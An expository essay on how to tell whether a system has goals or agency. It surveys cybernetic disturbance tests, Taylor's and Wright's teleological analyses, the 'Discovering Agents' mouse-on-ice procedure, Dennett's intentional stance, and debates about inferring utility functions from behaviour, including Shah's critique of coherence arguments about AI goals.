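But the scores depend on which disturbances the experimenter chooses. In a bowl 20 cm across, a ball at the bottom returns from every push that moves it less than 10 cm, so it scores perfectly on gentle pushes. If the pushes vary evenly from zero to 50 cm, it returns only one time in five. The scores also depend on the goal, which the experimenter has to choose before measuring anything. The same bacterium is fairly persistent in approaching food but very poor at keeping to a straight line.

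### Holding steady and acting for oneself

A system may fully meet these criteria and still not be an agent. *A Matter of Time* (López-Díaz and Gershenson, 2026), a theoretical paper on biological agency, argues that persistence and returning to a stable state are "too permissive" as sufficient conditions. Flames, hurricanes, thermostats and cells can all show stable or recurrent behaviour. If a system counts as an agent whenever an observer can name a state it seems to prefer, the concept of agency cannot distinguish standards the system generates for itself from those a user or observer imposes on it.

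One account distinguishes four properties that researchers often conflate. An autonomous system regenerates the structures that keep it going. Goal-directedness, defined more narrowly than it was by the cyberneticists, is behaviour that tends to keep the system viable. On this definition, a thermostat set to 20 °C would not be goal-directed, because it does not keep itself in existence by warming the room. Agency requires the system to anticipate possible futures and adjust its dealings with its surroundings accordingly. Open-endedness is the ability to change the range of futures open to the system.

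Requiring anticipation alone would not exclude machines. Rosenblueth and colleagues said in 1943 that predictive servomechanisms were easy to find, and Perry considered a migratory bird's early departure as automatic as a reflex. López-Díaz and Gershenson therefore require the anticipation to arise from the system's own organisation. The philosopher Hans Jonas had made a related complaint, which Nahas endorses, that cybernetics confused serving a purpose, as a torpedo serves the navy that launched it, with carrying one out.

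An observer can test part of this by damaging the mechanism itself, rather than disturbing what it controls, as pushing a torpedo or opening a window does. A cut thermostat wire stays cut, whereas a cell can often reseal a small tear in its membrane. A torpedo does not repair itself either, although it will turn back towards the ship if it is pushed off course while undamaged.

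## Criteria based on what would happen if consequences changed

Pushing a torpedo off course changes its position but not the effect of its steering. If an engineer instead swapped the cables to the rudder, so that the signal for a left turn produced a right turn, an ordinary target-seeking torpedo would keep turning away from every ship it detected. A helmsman whose wheel was connected backwards would probably steer the wrong way for a minute or two, then start turning the wheel the other way.

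The torpedo and the helmsman both recover from a push, so a disturbance test does not distinguish them. A stricter criterion counts behaviour as purposeful only if it occurs *because of* what it leads to, so that it would change if it led to something else. Perry had this in mind in 1917, and later philosophers and computer scientists have tried to define it precisely.

### Charles Taylor's law

The philosopher Charles Taylor (not the Richard Taylor who criticised the cyberneticists) stated the criterion as a law in *The Explanation of Behaviour* (1964). An animal's behaviour B is directed at a goal G if B occurs whenever B is required to bring about G. A law of this kind specifies one result that will come about unless something interferes, unlike Newton's principle of inertia, which specifies no particular direction or final state.

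In *Cognitive ethology*, Bennett restates the idea using what he calls an instrumental property. An animal has this property if its situation and build are such that doing action A soon would lead to outcome G shortly afterwards. An animal whose goal is to eat will reliably kill when killing would lead to eating, and climb when climbing would, as long as it is physically able to. This law therefore predicts behaviour in situations nobody has seen yet. If a monkey that climbs for fruit watches somebody move the fruit into a burrow, it should start digging.

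The physiologist Denis Noble objected to Taylor's account in 1967. Noble (2022) recalls in *Kathy Wilkes, Teleology, and the Explanation of Behaviour* that the account seemed to require that behaviour could differ without any corresponding difference in the nervous system. If the monkey climbs on one occasion and digs on another, something in its nerves must differ too, and that difference seems to explain the movements without reference to fruit.

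Taylor replied that his account needed no such gap. Suppose the behaviours B1, B2 and B3 occur with the neural states E1, E2 and E3. The neural states may form no explanatory pattern, while the behaviours form an obvious one, because all are ways of getting fruit. Noble answered that this made the validity of teleological explanation a conceptual issue, not an empirical one.

Noble seems right about the choice between the two descriptions, since a complete account of the monkey's nerves would predict the same movements as Taylor's law. But observation can still show whether the law holds for a particular animal. A hungry monkey that saw the fruit go into the burrow and kept climbing the tree would not fit the law, however we described its nerves.

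### Wright's analysis

The American philosopher Larry Wright put the emphasis on why the behaviour occurs. Trusted (1987), in *Teleological Explanations*, gives the formula from Wright's 1976 book, under which a system does B for the sake of G if and only if:

1. B tends to bring about G.
2. B occurs because it tends to bring about G.

Running for a bus tends both to help people catch it and to make them sweat. Both results meet condition 1, but people don't run for buses because running makes them sweat, so only catching the bus meets condition 2.

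It may seem odd that a tendency to produce a later result could cause anything now. Ruth Millikan argued that the formula makes sense only if it refers to the past, so that B occurs now because earlier instances of B brought about G. Koons (1998) defends Wright's wording in *Teleology as Higher-Order Causation*, arguing that a general fact about the world, such as the fact that things like B lead to G, can help to explain what happens now. Nissen, in *Wright on Teleological Descriptions of Goal-Directed Behavior*, was not persuaded that Wright had avoided the problem of causes that come after their effects.

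Learned behaviour makes the dispute easier to see. A rat that gets food by pressing a lever presses it more often, and gradually stops after the experimenter disconnects the feeder. A dog that salivates at the sound of a bell gets its food whether it salivates or not. The psychologist B. F. Skinner called behaviour like the rat's "operant" and claimed that it was essentially the field of purpose. *Explanation, Teleology, and Operant Behaviorism* (Ringen, 1976) argues that Charles Taylor's analysis gives this claim some support, though fairly limited. For a while after the feeder stops working, the rat keeps pressing because of what pressing used to do. This fits Millikan's wording better than Wright's. An observer who saw only this period might wrongly conclude that the pressing had nothing to do with food.

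A common objection to Wright is that his formula covers too much. Koons describes ice that keeps a crack in a rock open. The ice is still there because it keeps the crack open, so it meets both conditions. Similarly, fast water in a channel prevents silt from settling, and it runs fast because there is no silt. Few people would say that the ice or the water does this for the sake of anything.

The philosopher Andrew Woodfield therefore wanted to add that the result must be good for the thing that produces it, which would exclude ice because ice has no welfare. Koons tries to exclude ice without making goodness a separate requirement. Koons requires that a thing's functions form a mostly harmonious whole, in which carrying out one function makes many of the others more likely to succeed, and that this harmony help to explain why things of that kind exist. A heart and lungs support each other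 in this way, but the ice has nothing comparable.

This reply works for the ice, but it requires a lot of information. To judge whether a moth flies for the sake of finding a mate, an observer would have to know how the moth's other functions fit together and how moths came to exist. Koons also intends the definition to exclude everything in inanimate nature, so nobody could use it to defend a universal teleological principle.

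### A mouse on ice

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) turned the idea into an experimental procedure. They define an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions had different effects on the world. Their main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The mouse chooses to go left or right, but the floor is icy, so with probability 0.75 it ends up on the side it chose, and otherwise it slips to the other side. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The mouse's utility is 1 if it gets the cheese and 0 if it doesn't.

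A causal graph represents this with a point for each variable. An arrow runs from one variable to another if changing the first, while holding everything else fixed, can change the second. Here the choice D affects the position X, and the position affects the utility U:

D → X → U

A clockwork mouse that always goes right would have the same graph. To distinguish the two mice, Kenton and colleagues give each ordinary variable a mechanism variable, which represents the rule by which the ordinary variable depends on its causes. The mechanism for X is how slippery the ice is, the mechanism for U is where the cheese is likely to be, and the mechanism for D is the mouse's decision rule. An arrow from the mechanism for U to the mechanism for D means that the mouse would follow a different rule if the cheese were likely to be somewhere else.

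The best rule depends on both of the other mechanisms:

| Chance of ending up on the chosen side | Chance that the cheese is on the right | Chance of cheese if the mouse chooses right | Chance of cheese if it chooses left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.30 |

A mouse that is after the cheese should switch to the left if only one of the two probabilities changes, and go right if both do. The clockwork mouse always goes right. It gets as much cheese as the real mouse when neither probability has changed or both have, so an observer can tell them apart only when exactly one has changed.

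The mouse must also have a chance to find out about the change. If the experimenter moves the cheese once, without the mouse seeing, the mouse's failure to respond shows nothing. The experimenter therefore has to keep the new arrangement for many trials, until the mouse has settled on a rule.

Finding the arrows is laborious but simple. The experimenter fixes every variable except one, changes one of the fixed values, and checks whether the free variable responds. With three ordinary variables and three mechanisms, there are 30 pairs of changed and free variables to check.

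Two further experiments show what goal the mouse is pursuing. In one, the experimenter gives out cheese regardless of where the mouse ends up. The mouse should then stop adapting to how slippery the ice is, which shows that its position mattered only as a means to the cheese. In the other, the experimenter carries the mouse to a square chosen in advance, whatever it tries to do. If the mouse then stops adapting to the cheese's location, it had been adapting because its choice affected the outcome. The procedure then labels D as a decision and U as the utility that the decision serves.

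Kenton and colleagues prove that this gives the right answer under certain assumptions, such as that agents always choose the best available rule and never switch between equally good rules for no reason. Real mice are less reliable, so an experimenter would have to look for a change in how often they go each way.

### Stones and what they could find out

The paper's example of a non-agent is a rock of exactly the right size to block a pipe. The rock stops the water as well as anything could, but it would not change if the pipe were wider. Kenton and colleagues point out that a method that considers only what a system actually does, like that of Orseau, McGill and Legg, might mistake such a rock for an agent.

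A falling stone also fails the test. If somebody stands to win a pound when the stone lands, and the bet changes so that they lose a pound instead, the stone falls along the same path. The result is similar if we suppose that the stone's end is to get as low as possible, which is more plausible than an interest in money. A stone placed just to the left of the top of a ridge rolls left into a shallow hollow. If someone digs a deep shaft on the right, the stone still rolls left, although going over the top would now take it much lower. A gust of wind could change the stone's path, but only by pushing it, not by changing where the path leads.

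A believer in universal purpose could reply that the stone doesn't know about the shaft. This reply has some force, because the mouse would also fail if it had no chance to learn where the cheese was. But we know how to inform a mouse, and nobody can say what would count as informing a stone. Unless the believer can describe a way, the claim that the stone would adapt if it knew predicts nothing an observer could check.

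### Where the system ends

The result can depend on how much an observer includes in the system. If someone alters a heater so that it cools the room, an existing thermostat will still switch it on in the cold, so it is not an agent by this definition. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known what the heater would do. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the thermostat and the process that created it, taken together, as an agent. They treat most AI systems that learn by trial and error the same way: the training process is an agent, but the policy it produces generally isn't, because the policy stops changing when training ends.

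The same reasoning would apply to the torpedo with swapped cables, which doesn't adapt, although its engineers would. It might also apply to the moth that flies towards a scent on an insecticide-coated surface. The individual moth doesn't adapt, but if such traps were common for long enough, natural selection would presumably favour moths that avoided them.

If the experimenter records the mouse's position but not whether it gets the cheese, the procedure will label the position as the utility. Kenton and colleagues accept that the labels depend on the variables in the model, and they advise including only variables that somebody knows how to measure and change.

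MacDermott and colleagues, two of whom also worked on *Discovering Agents*, have other criticisms. Somebody has to decide by hand which variables are mechanisms, and the definition gives no rule for this. If they label the cheese's location as a mechanism, the procedure finds an agent, but if they treat it as an ordinary variable that the mouse can see, the procedure finds none, although the situation is essentially the same. The procedure also gives only a yes or a no, whereas MacDermott and colleagues want a measure of degree. They describe the procedure as theoretical rather than practical.

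Repeated trials partly answer the complaint about labels, because a mechanism can be defined as whatever stays the same within a trial and changes only between trials. This is easy to apply in a laboratory, where the experimenter decides when each trial starts, but it is less clear what a trial would be for a wild mouse or a river. MacDermott and colleagues also see an advantage in the earlier approach. Their own measure depends on the situations in which they observe a system, and they suggest that changing those situations may help to separate its true goals from others that happen to fit.

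### Reading goals from the mechanism

Someone who knows exactly how a machine works may not need to experiment on it. Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, assume this knowledge, though they admit that doing so is a strong assumption. They check whether the machine's internal states can be interpreted as beliefs, and whether its outputs are the best actions given those beliefs and some goal. A POMDP (partially observable Markov decision process) is a standard mathematical problem in which an agent receives imperfect signals about a hidden situation and must act to collect as much reward as it can over time.

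Suppose a torpedo keeps a count, adding one when it detects a ping on the right and subtracting one when it detects a ping on the left. It steers right if the count is above zero and left otherwise. If four pings in five come from the side where the ship is, each ping on the right should quadruple the odds that the ship is there. We can therefore interpret a count of 2 as odds of 16 to 1 in favour of the right. After another ping on the right, Bayes' rule gives odds of 64 to 1, which matches a count of 3. This interpretation stays consistent with Bayes' rule after every ping, and steering towards the more likely side is the best action if the goal is to reach the ship.

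The beliefs have to be consistent but not necessarily correct, so the counter supports the same reading even if the pings come from a decoy. Unlike the experiments with the mouse, Biehl and Virgo's check depends only on the machine, not on its surroundings or on who made it.

However, more than one reading can pass the check. If we assume instead that four pings in five come from the side opposite the ship, we can read the same torpedo as believing that the ship is on the left and trying to avoid it. Any machine that follows fixed rules without randomness passes on at least one reading, which treats the hidden situation as a copy of the machine's own internal state and rewards the machine for whatever it does. Biehl and Virgo avoid part of this difficulty by applying the word "agent" to a machine together with a particular interpretation, not to the machine alone. But this means the resident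 of the workshop cannot use their definition to tell whether the torpedo has a goal in any sense in which a clock lacks one.

Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, also look at the mechanism, because they think that behaviour alone can mislead. The best poker player at a table may lose through bad cards, for example. They propose three classes of system, according to how the output R depends on the input I, apart from random noise ε:

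- In Class I, the output is a scaled copy of the input, R(t) = α(t)I(t) + ε(t), and the system has no memory. They give simple reflexes as an example.
- In Class II, R(t) = T[I(t)] + ε(t), where T can discard information or depend on past inputs, but is itself fixed. They suggest that this may describe some people with blindsight, who respond to objects that they are not aware of seeing.
- In Class III, the transformation itself changes as a result of what the system has done before.

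They argue that only Class III systems can be agents, but not that all Class III systems are. This requirement excludes the torpedo with swapped cables, whose steering rule never changes, but not the helmsman. It may not exclude a riverbed either, since each flood changes how the bed carries the next one.

The lower classes need clearer boundaries. Kagan and colleagues put classical on/off thermostats in Class I and "bang-bang" thermostats in Class II, although both are the same kind of device. They also say that an observer could work out a Class I system's input from its output, but someone who knows only that a heater is on cannot work out the room's temperature. The mistake does not affect their conclusion about agency, because a thermostat would have to be in Class III to be an agent.

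### Changing the consequences of everything

None of these methods requires the resident to find a purposeless machine. The resident could swap the cables on each torpedo in turn and compare its steering before and after. Torpedoes with fixed steering would fail, so by this criterion the workshop would not be purposeful throughout. If every machine learned to correct its steering, they would all pass, and each pass would still be evidence because the machine could have failed. The resident does need to be able to change the machine's connections, or to have a model good enough to predict what such a change would do.

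We cannot run this kind of test on the universe as a whole. On Wright's analysis, to claim that the laws of nature are as they are for the sake of producing life is to claim that they tend to produce life and that they hold because they tend to produce it. To test this as we test the mouse, we would have to make these laws lead to something else and see whether other laws replaced them. An observer inside the universe cannot do this, because any change the observer makes will follow the existing laws. The experimenter who moves the cheese is outside the causal graph of the mouse, but a graph of everything would include the experimenter. We also could not run repeated trials because, as Hume noted, there is only one universe.

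Physicists can calculate what would happen if some laws were different. If gravity were stronger, for example, stars would burn out sooner. But this does not show whether the laws depend on their consequences, just as calculating how much cheese the mouse would get by going left does not show whether it would go left if the cheese were there. To find out, we would need a trusted model of how the laws came to hold, and physicists normally take the laws as given.

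Biehl and Virgo's check doesn't require an experiment, but it applies to machines with inputs and outputs, and the universe as a whole has neither. They note that we may have to explain how to pick out a candidate from "a causally closed universe" before we can ask which physical systems are agents.

A universal principle is usually a claim about every process, though, and we can test many processes one at a time. Stones and rivers show no sign of adapting when their motion leads somewhere else. Someone defending the principle can still include the process that created them, as Kenton and colleagues do with the thermostat. They could argue that a creator who wanted stones to end up elsewhere would have made them fall differently. We can test the thermostat's designers by giving them a heater that cools and seeing what they build, but we can't run a similar test on a creator of stones.

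## The intentional stance and why any behaviour fits some goal

We can always say that a stone wanted to take whatever path it took, so we learn nothing about a mouse from finding that its behaviour also fits some goal. The philosopher Daniel Dennett suggested judging descriptions in terms of goals by how much they help us predict behaviour, and much of the later formal work on goals either builds on this suggestion or criticises it.

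### Three ways to predict what something will do

Dennett distinguished three strategies of prediction, which he called stances. From the physical stance, we predict what a thing will do from its composition and the laws of physics. A cook takes this stance when predicting what will happen to a pot left too long on the burner. From the design stance, we assume that a thing will work as designed. Almost anyone can tell from the front of an alarm clock when it will ring, without knowing whether it contains a spring or a battery. But if somebody pumps the clock full of liquid helium, we can no longer rely on its design and have to return to the physical stance.

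Neither the design stance nor the physical stance is much use to someone playing chess against a computer. In *Intentional Systems* (1971), Dennett remarked that people generally reserve the physical stance for breakdowns. It is easy to predict that an unplugged computer won't answer, but working out its next chess move from its physical state would be hopeless. Its opponent does better to treat it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, which Dennett calls the intentional stance.

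*True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) sets out how the intentional stance works. We first decide to treat the system as rational. We then work out what it ought to believe, based on its situation and what it has been able to observe, and what it ought to want. Finally, we predict that it will do whatever best serves those wants, given those beliefs. For example, we predict that a chess computer will not take a knight if it "knows" that it would later lose a rook as a result.

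Such a prediction can be useful even if it doesn't single out one move. Suppose a player has 30 legal moves, only six of which are sensible. Someone who knows only the rules gives each move a probability of 1/30, while someone who expects a sensible move gives each of the six a probability of 1/6. If the player always chooses one of the six, the intentional prediction gives each move played five times the probability that the rules-only prediction does. Over ten such moves, it gives the sequence played 5<sup>10</sup> times the probability, or nearly ten million times.

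Dennett also applied the strategy to much simpler things, such as a clam that keeps its shell closed until it is convinced the danger has passed. An electrician once told him that lightning always wants to find the best way to the ground but can be tricked into taking another. The way to protect a water pump is therefore to give the lightning a better path and make that path more obvious. Dennett did not take all these cases equally seriously, but he thought it interesting that the strategy worked even a little in the worst of them.

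### The lectern

He then asked whether the strategy ever fails. We could suppose that the lectern in a lecture room believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. A rational agent with that belief and desire would stay put, so the strategy correctly predicts what the lectern does. If that correct prediction is enough to make the lectern an intentional system, then everything is an intentional system.

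Dennett answers that the prediction tells us nothing we did not already know. We knew that the lectern would do nothing, and we made up a belief and a desire to match. A lectern with this desire would almost certainly stay where it is, but so would a lectern with no desires, so the likelihood ratio is about 1. If the lectern had been on wheels and had rolled away during the lecture, we could have said that it wanted to leave.

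A thermostat is a less clear case. People who don't understand its mechanism may find it useful to think that it turns off the boiler when it believes the room is warm enough, but an engineer doesn't need to. It is also unclear what such a belief would be about. If someone connected the same device to a water tank or a train, the state we read as "too cold" would mean "too empty" or "too slow".

Dennett imagines improving the thermostat step by step. It gets an eye that can recognise people shivering, and enough knowledge of geography to conclude that it is probably somewhere cold if it learns that it is in Winnipeg in December. It also chooses the boiler's fuel and buys it from the cheapest reliable dealer. Each addition makes the device harder to use for another job without rebuilding it, and leaves fewer plausible interpretations of its internal states. There may eventually be only one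 interpretation left in practice, though never in principle. A system's goal can therefore be more or less definite, depending on how richly its states connect with its surroundings.

### Martians who need only physics

The engineer who can do without the thermostat's beliefs raises a problem for Dennett. If describing a system in terms of goals is justified only because it helps us predict what the system will do, it might not be justified for a cleverer observer. The philosopher Robert Nozick made this objection by imagining Martians who can predict everything people do by calculating the movements of particles. To them, we would be as simple as thermostats are to engineers, and it might seem that from their point of view we have no beliefs or goals.

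Dennett replied that the Martians would be missing something. Suppose they watch a stockbroker order 500 shares of General Motors, and correctly predict how his fingers will move as he dials and how his vocal cords will vibrate. Countless other movements, by this broker or somebody else, would have had the same effect on the market. A Martian who doesn't see that these are all ways of placing the same order has missed a real pattern.

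He also imagined a Martian and a human competing to make predictions. Both hear Mrs Gardner on the telephone to her husband, who is coming home within the hour with his boss. She asks him to pick up a bottle of wine. The human predicts that a car will soon arrive with two people in it, one of them carrying a bottle. The human's success looks like magic to the Martian, who makes the same prediction only after calculating every turn on the way, including the braking that prevents a collision five miles from the house.

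The Martians could presumably also calculate what would have happened if the broker had dialled with his other hand, or if another broker had placed the order. Working through these cases one at a time, they would get each one right, but they would lack the generalisation that covers them all. Similarly, someone could use Denis Noble's account of the monkey's nerves to predict each movement without mentioning fruit. It is harder to say whether people who lack the generalisation are missing a fact or only a convenience.

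### A utility function for everything

There is a formal version of the lectern. Let π be any policy, let h be everything that has happened to a system so far, and let a be an action it could take next. Then define a utility function U as follows:

U(h, a) = 1 if a is the action that π takes after h, and 0 otherwise

A system that follows π gets 1 at every step. That is the maximum, so π is the best policy for this utility function, and any system that departs from it does worse.

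Suppose a robot does nothing but jerk its arm left or right once a second, and over ten seconds it produces the sequence LRRLRLLLRL. If a utility function gives one point for each jerk that matches this sequence, the robot scores 10. Every other sequence scores 9 or less, and a robot that chose by tossing coins would score 5 on average. For each of the 1,024 possible sequences, some utility function makes that sequence the only best one. If the robot breaks down after six seconds, we can write a function that rewards it for breaking down at exactly that moment.

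A stone has even more goals than the robot by this count. Because it can only lie where it is, it does as well as it can under any utility function, including one that rewards it for getting cheese. Rajcic and Søgaard use this example to show how easily incapacity can be mistaken for optimal behaviour. They accept that MacDermott and colleagues' measure may already handle the stone, because it gives no credit for a goal that a system cannot affect. They are less sure that it handles a mouse that ends up in the same black hole whichever way it turns, since one can model the mouse as choosing between different states that have the same utility.

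Computer scientists met the same difficulty when they tried to infer goals from behaviour. In *inverse reinforcement learning*, a program observes what someone does and looks for a reward function (a rule that gives each situation a number) that would make this behaviour the best available. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell reported in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) that many reward functions usually fit the same behaviour. The simplest gives every situation the same reward. If that reward is 1, a hundred steps add up to 100 whatever anyone does in them, so every policy is optimal.

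Ng and Russell proposed choosing a reward function under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by as much as possible. This excludes a constant reward, under which every policy scores the same. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* points out that we want a reward function to distinguish desired policies from undesired ones.

### Coherence without a goal

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, used the construction in 2018 against a common argument about advanced AI. The argument starts from theorems about consistent choice, known as coherence arguments. Suppose someone prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries and cherries to apples, and will pay a penny for each improvement. Starting with an apple, this person will pay to swap it for a cherry, pay again to swap the cherry for a banana, and pay a third time to get the apple back. Coherence arguments are supposed to show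 that anyone who does not want to lose money this way must act as if maximising the expected value of some utility function. Some people inferred that a very intelligent AI system would maximise a utility function and would therefore pursue its goals relentlessly.

Shah objected to the final step. Any behaviour, including that of a robot that only twitches, maximises some utility function, so being a maximiser does not imply being goal-directed. Even the person with the fruit might have a utility function that values the swaps themselves at more than the three pennies they cost. Shah concluded that a case for expecting AI systems to have goals needs a further premise, such as that people will want systems that bring about particular outcomes, but did not conclude that AI systems will lack goals.

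Shah's critics mostly accepted the construction but thought it missed what mattered. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* grants that every object in the universe perfectly maximises the utility function that gives 1 to the actual consequences of its behaviour and 0 to any others. It adds that this rarely makes it a good idea to model the object as a maximiser, and that when it is a good idea, the object will seem goal-directed, at least to the person doing the modelling. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* also concedes that one can fit a utility function to a creature that just twitches, though its title makes clear that it draws a stronger connection between coherence and goal-directedness than Shah does. The comment's reply is close to Dennett's answer about the lectern and seems right, but it means that we now pick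 out goal-directed systems by whether it is useful to model them as maximisers, rather than by whether their behaviour is coherent.

### Having a goal and fitting one

The construction proves that we can *describe* everything as having a goal, but not that everything has one. Some utility function is certain to fit the twitching robot whether or not the robot has a goal, so finding one gives a likelihood ratio of exactly 1. For the same reason, the fact that every process maximises something is not evidence of universal purpose, since it would also be true in a world without purposes.

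The description is evidence only if it could have failed to fit. One way to make that possible is to require the goal to be simple. The devices that Orseau, McGill and Legg considered assign one of four moves to each of 24 situations, so specifying one takes 48 bits. If we allow only goals that can be specified in ten bits, and each has a single best policy, then at most 1,024 policies fit a permitted goal, or about one in 275 billion of all possible policies. A device that follows one of them is very unlikely to do so by accident. The utility function that rewards a device for doing whatever it does is excluded, because it takes as many bits to specify as the device itself.

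Another restriction is that goals must be about outcomes, not the actions that lead to them. Suppose a robot can stay where it is or move freely between three rooms, and its utility function scores each minute according to the room it is in. A robot that goes to the kitchen and stays there fits a function that gives 1 point per minute for the kitchen and 0 for the other rooms. A robot that circles through the rooms all day, spending equal time in each, does not fit that function, because it would score 20 points in an hour when it could have scored 60. The circling robot fits only a function that scores every room equally, since otherwise it would do better to stay in the highest-scoring room. The same is true of a robot that, like a lectern, stays wherever somebody puts it.

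The result depends on what counts as an outcome. If an outcome includes the time, the function can assign a high value to being in the kitchen at noon and in the hall a minute later, and the circling robot again counts as having a goal. But if we leave too much out of the outcome, we exclude real purposes. A night watchman also circles through the rooms, to check them for fire. To represent that goal, the outcome has to include how long ago he last looked into each room.

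Dennett's own restriction, that the description must improve our predictions, makes fewer assumptions about what goals are like. The function for the twitching robot fails because we can extend it to the eleventh second only after seeing what the robot does then. "The torpedo is trying to hit the ship" does better, because someone who has watched one approach can use it to predict the next, from a different direction and towards a different ship. The resident of the workshop could make this comparison for every machine.

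### When the system may be irrational

Simplicity is a less reliable guide if we don't know how well a system pursues its goals. People often fail to do what would get them what they want, so a program that infers their goals from their behaviour has to allow for mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, therefore divide the explanation of a policy into a reward function R and a planner p, which turns a reward function into behaviour. The planner includes all of the system's rationality and all of its biases. A pair fits the observed policy π if:

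p(R) = π

They first show that every reward function fits every policy. For any R, there is a planner that produces π, if only the one that produces π no matter what the reward is. Take a mouse that always runs to the side where it smells cheese. Its behaviour fits all of these pairs:

| How the mouse plans | What the mouse gets rewarded for | What this amounts to |
|---|---|---|
| It picks the best action | Getting cheese | It wants cheese and acts sensibly |
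| It picks the worst action | Avoiding cheese | It hates cheese and always defeats itself |
| It ignores rewards | Nothing | It wants nothing and runs that way regardless |
| It picks the action with the highest immediate reward | Doing whatever it does | It wants to make exactly the moves it makes |

Moving the cheese doesn't help, because a mouse that hated cheese and always picked the worst action would follow it to the new place.

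Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the simplest explanation is not the sensible one. They measure how simple something is by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any pair that fits the mouse can generate the mouse's behaviour with one extra instruction, so no such pair can be much shorter than the shortest program for that behaviour. A few more instructions turn that shortest program into the reading in which the mouse wants nothing, or the one in which it wants to do what it does. These two readings are therefore always about as simple as any reading can be. The self-defeating reading differs from the sensible one only by two minus signs, so simplicity cannot decide between those either.

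They think the sensible reading of human behaviour is longer than the silly ones, because it has to include all our biases, which are complicated. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for various goods. A full account of that bias would have to explain why the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. They acknowledge that this part of their case is mostly qualitative. The formal part requires a "reasonable" programming language, since one could always invent a language that expresses a favourite explanation in a single character.

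Despite this result, part of the goal remains in the description. The shortest program for a strong chess computer's moves presumably contains a search for lines of play that end in checkmate. The reading on which the computer wants nothing is short because it includes the same search without calling checkmate a reward. We can therefore use simplicity to infer that the search is there, since a list of positions and replies would be far longer, but not to decide whether a system that carries out such a search has a goal.

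Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that inferring goals from behaviour requires "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational, which observation alone cannot supply. They infer that people share such assumptions, because we often agree about one another's goals. Dennett makes his assumptions explicit. He starts from perfect rationality, revises downwards as necessary, and attributes to people the desires they ought to have, such as for food, comfort and survival. These rules exclude the self-defeating mouse before any observation is made.

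### Whether anything objective remains

If an observer has to make assumptions before identifying any goal, the goal may seem to come from the observer. Rajcic and Søgaard take roughly this view. They hold that measuring goal-directedness shows only how well a system fits the model someone uses to describe it, and that several interpretations can be equally valid if each predicts successfully in its own context.

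Much of their case concerns how precisely to specify a goal. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or anything that will relieve its hunger. It may want to eat the cheese now or only to claim it for later. They think there is no general way to distinguish a goal from the same goal with one more condition added. But experiments could help answer several of their questions. Someone can replace the cheese with another piece, or make it impossible to eat until the next day, and see whether the mouse still runs. Such tests will never settle every detail, but we can't give the exact length of a coastline either, and we don't conclude that its length depends on the observer.

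Rajcic and Søgaard also argue against looking for goals inside a system. They trained up to 1,000 simple neural networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained classifiers to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard suggest that goals are not directly encoded, because too many different sets of weights can serve the same goal. But the weights determine everything such a network does, so unless the same weights would work for both tasks, someone could find out which one a network had learned by running it on examples of each. The experiment shows that the difference is hard to see in the weights, which is what Dennett would expect. He thought that the many ways of ordering shares have nothing in common at the level of fingers and vocal cords, and he took this as a reason to look for the pattern at a higher level,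 not to doubt that it exists.

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, extend the argument from goals to agency as a whole. In their view, nobody can say whether a system is an agent without first adopting a reference frame, which consists of four commitments:

- A boundary between the system and its surroundings. The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a person with a stick, which can count as part of the person or as part of the world.
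- A set of causal variables, to decide whether the system is the source of its own actions. A wall that falls when a wrecking ball hits it presumably is not.
- A principle for telling meaningful goals from meaningless ones. Without one, a broken thermostat that always outputs 20° has the goal of setting the room to 20°, and a rock may have the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock.
- A decision about which changes in behaviour count as adapting. A rule that gives a different output for each input adapts in one sense, but in another it never changes.

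Abel and colleagues call these choices arbitrary and leave a formal proof to later work, but they do show that more than one choice is often plausible. Some choices may still be better than others, and once the frame is fixed, the answer may not be up to the observer. A passenger walking down a train, for example, has one speed relative to the carriage and another relative to the track, and can be wrong about both. They suggest that one might choose frames by how well they predict or explain, an idea they credit to Dennett.

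Dennett replied to this kind of worry that we are free to adopt the intentional stance or not, but that how well it works if we do is a perfectly objective matter. Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, supports this with a simpler case. He printed several frames of 900 dots, each with the same five black bars but different amounts of random noise. One can transmit any frame by listing its dots one by one, which produces a 900-bit list that Dennett calls the bit map. On his definition, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the bit map, "whether or not anyone can concoct it".

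If only nine dots are out of place, one can describe the bars briefly and then list the exceptions. Ten bits are enough to identify one dot among 900, so the list takes 90 bits. If 225 dots are out of place, such a list would take 2,250 bits, more than the bit map, but a more efficient code could record the exceptions in about 730. The bars would therefore still be a real pattern, even for someone who hadn't thought of that code. When half of the dots are wrong, no code is shorter on average than the bit map, so the pattern is gone.

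The utility function that rewards a robot for its own twitches lists every twitch, so it is a bit map in another notation. "It wants to do what it does" is a very short description, but it is useless to anyone who doesn't already know what the robot does. Dennett discusses a similar trick in a footnote, where someone names the frames A to F and transmits each of them as a single letter. A single letter is enough only because the receiver already has the frames. If every possible frame had to have a name, the names would need 900 bits.

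A description in terms of goals is evidence of a purpose only if it does better than other short descriptions, as well as being shorter than the bit map. Some later researchers have turned this comparison into numerical measures. Black bars can be described in less space than their bit map, but they have no goal. Newton's laws describe a falling stone very briefly, and do so better than a description in terms of goals. The twitching robot may get its movements from a pseudo-random number generator, a short program whose output looks random, in which case the pattern in its twitches is real but has nothing to do with wanting. A physical description of the stockbroker would have to cover an enormous number of particles, so the intentional one is much shorter, although it leaves out how his fingers move.

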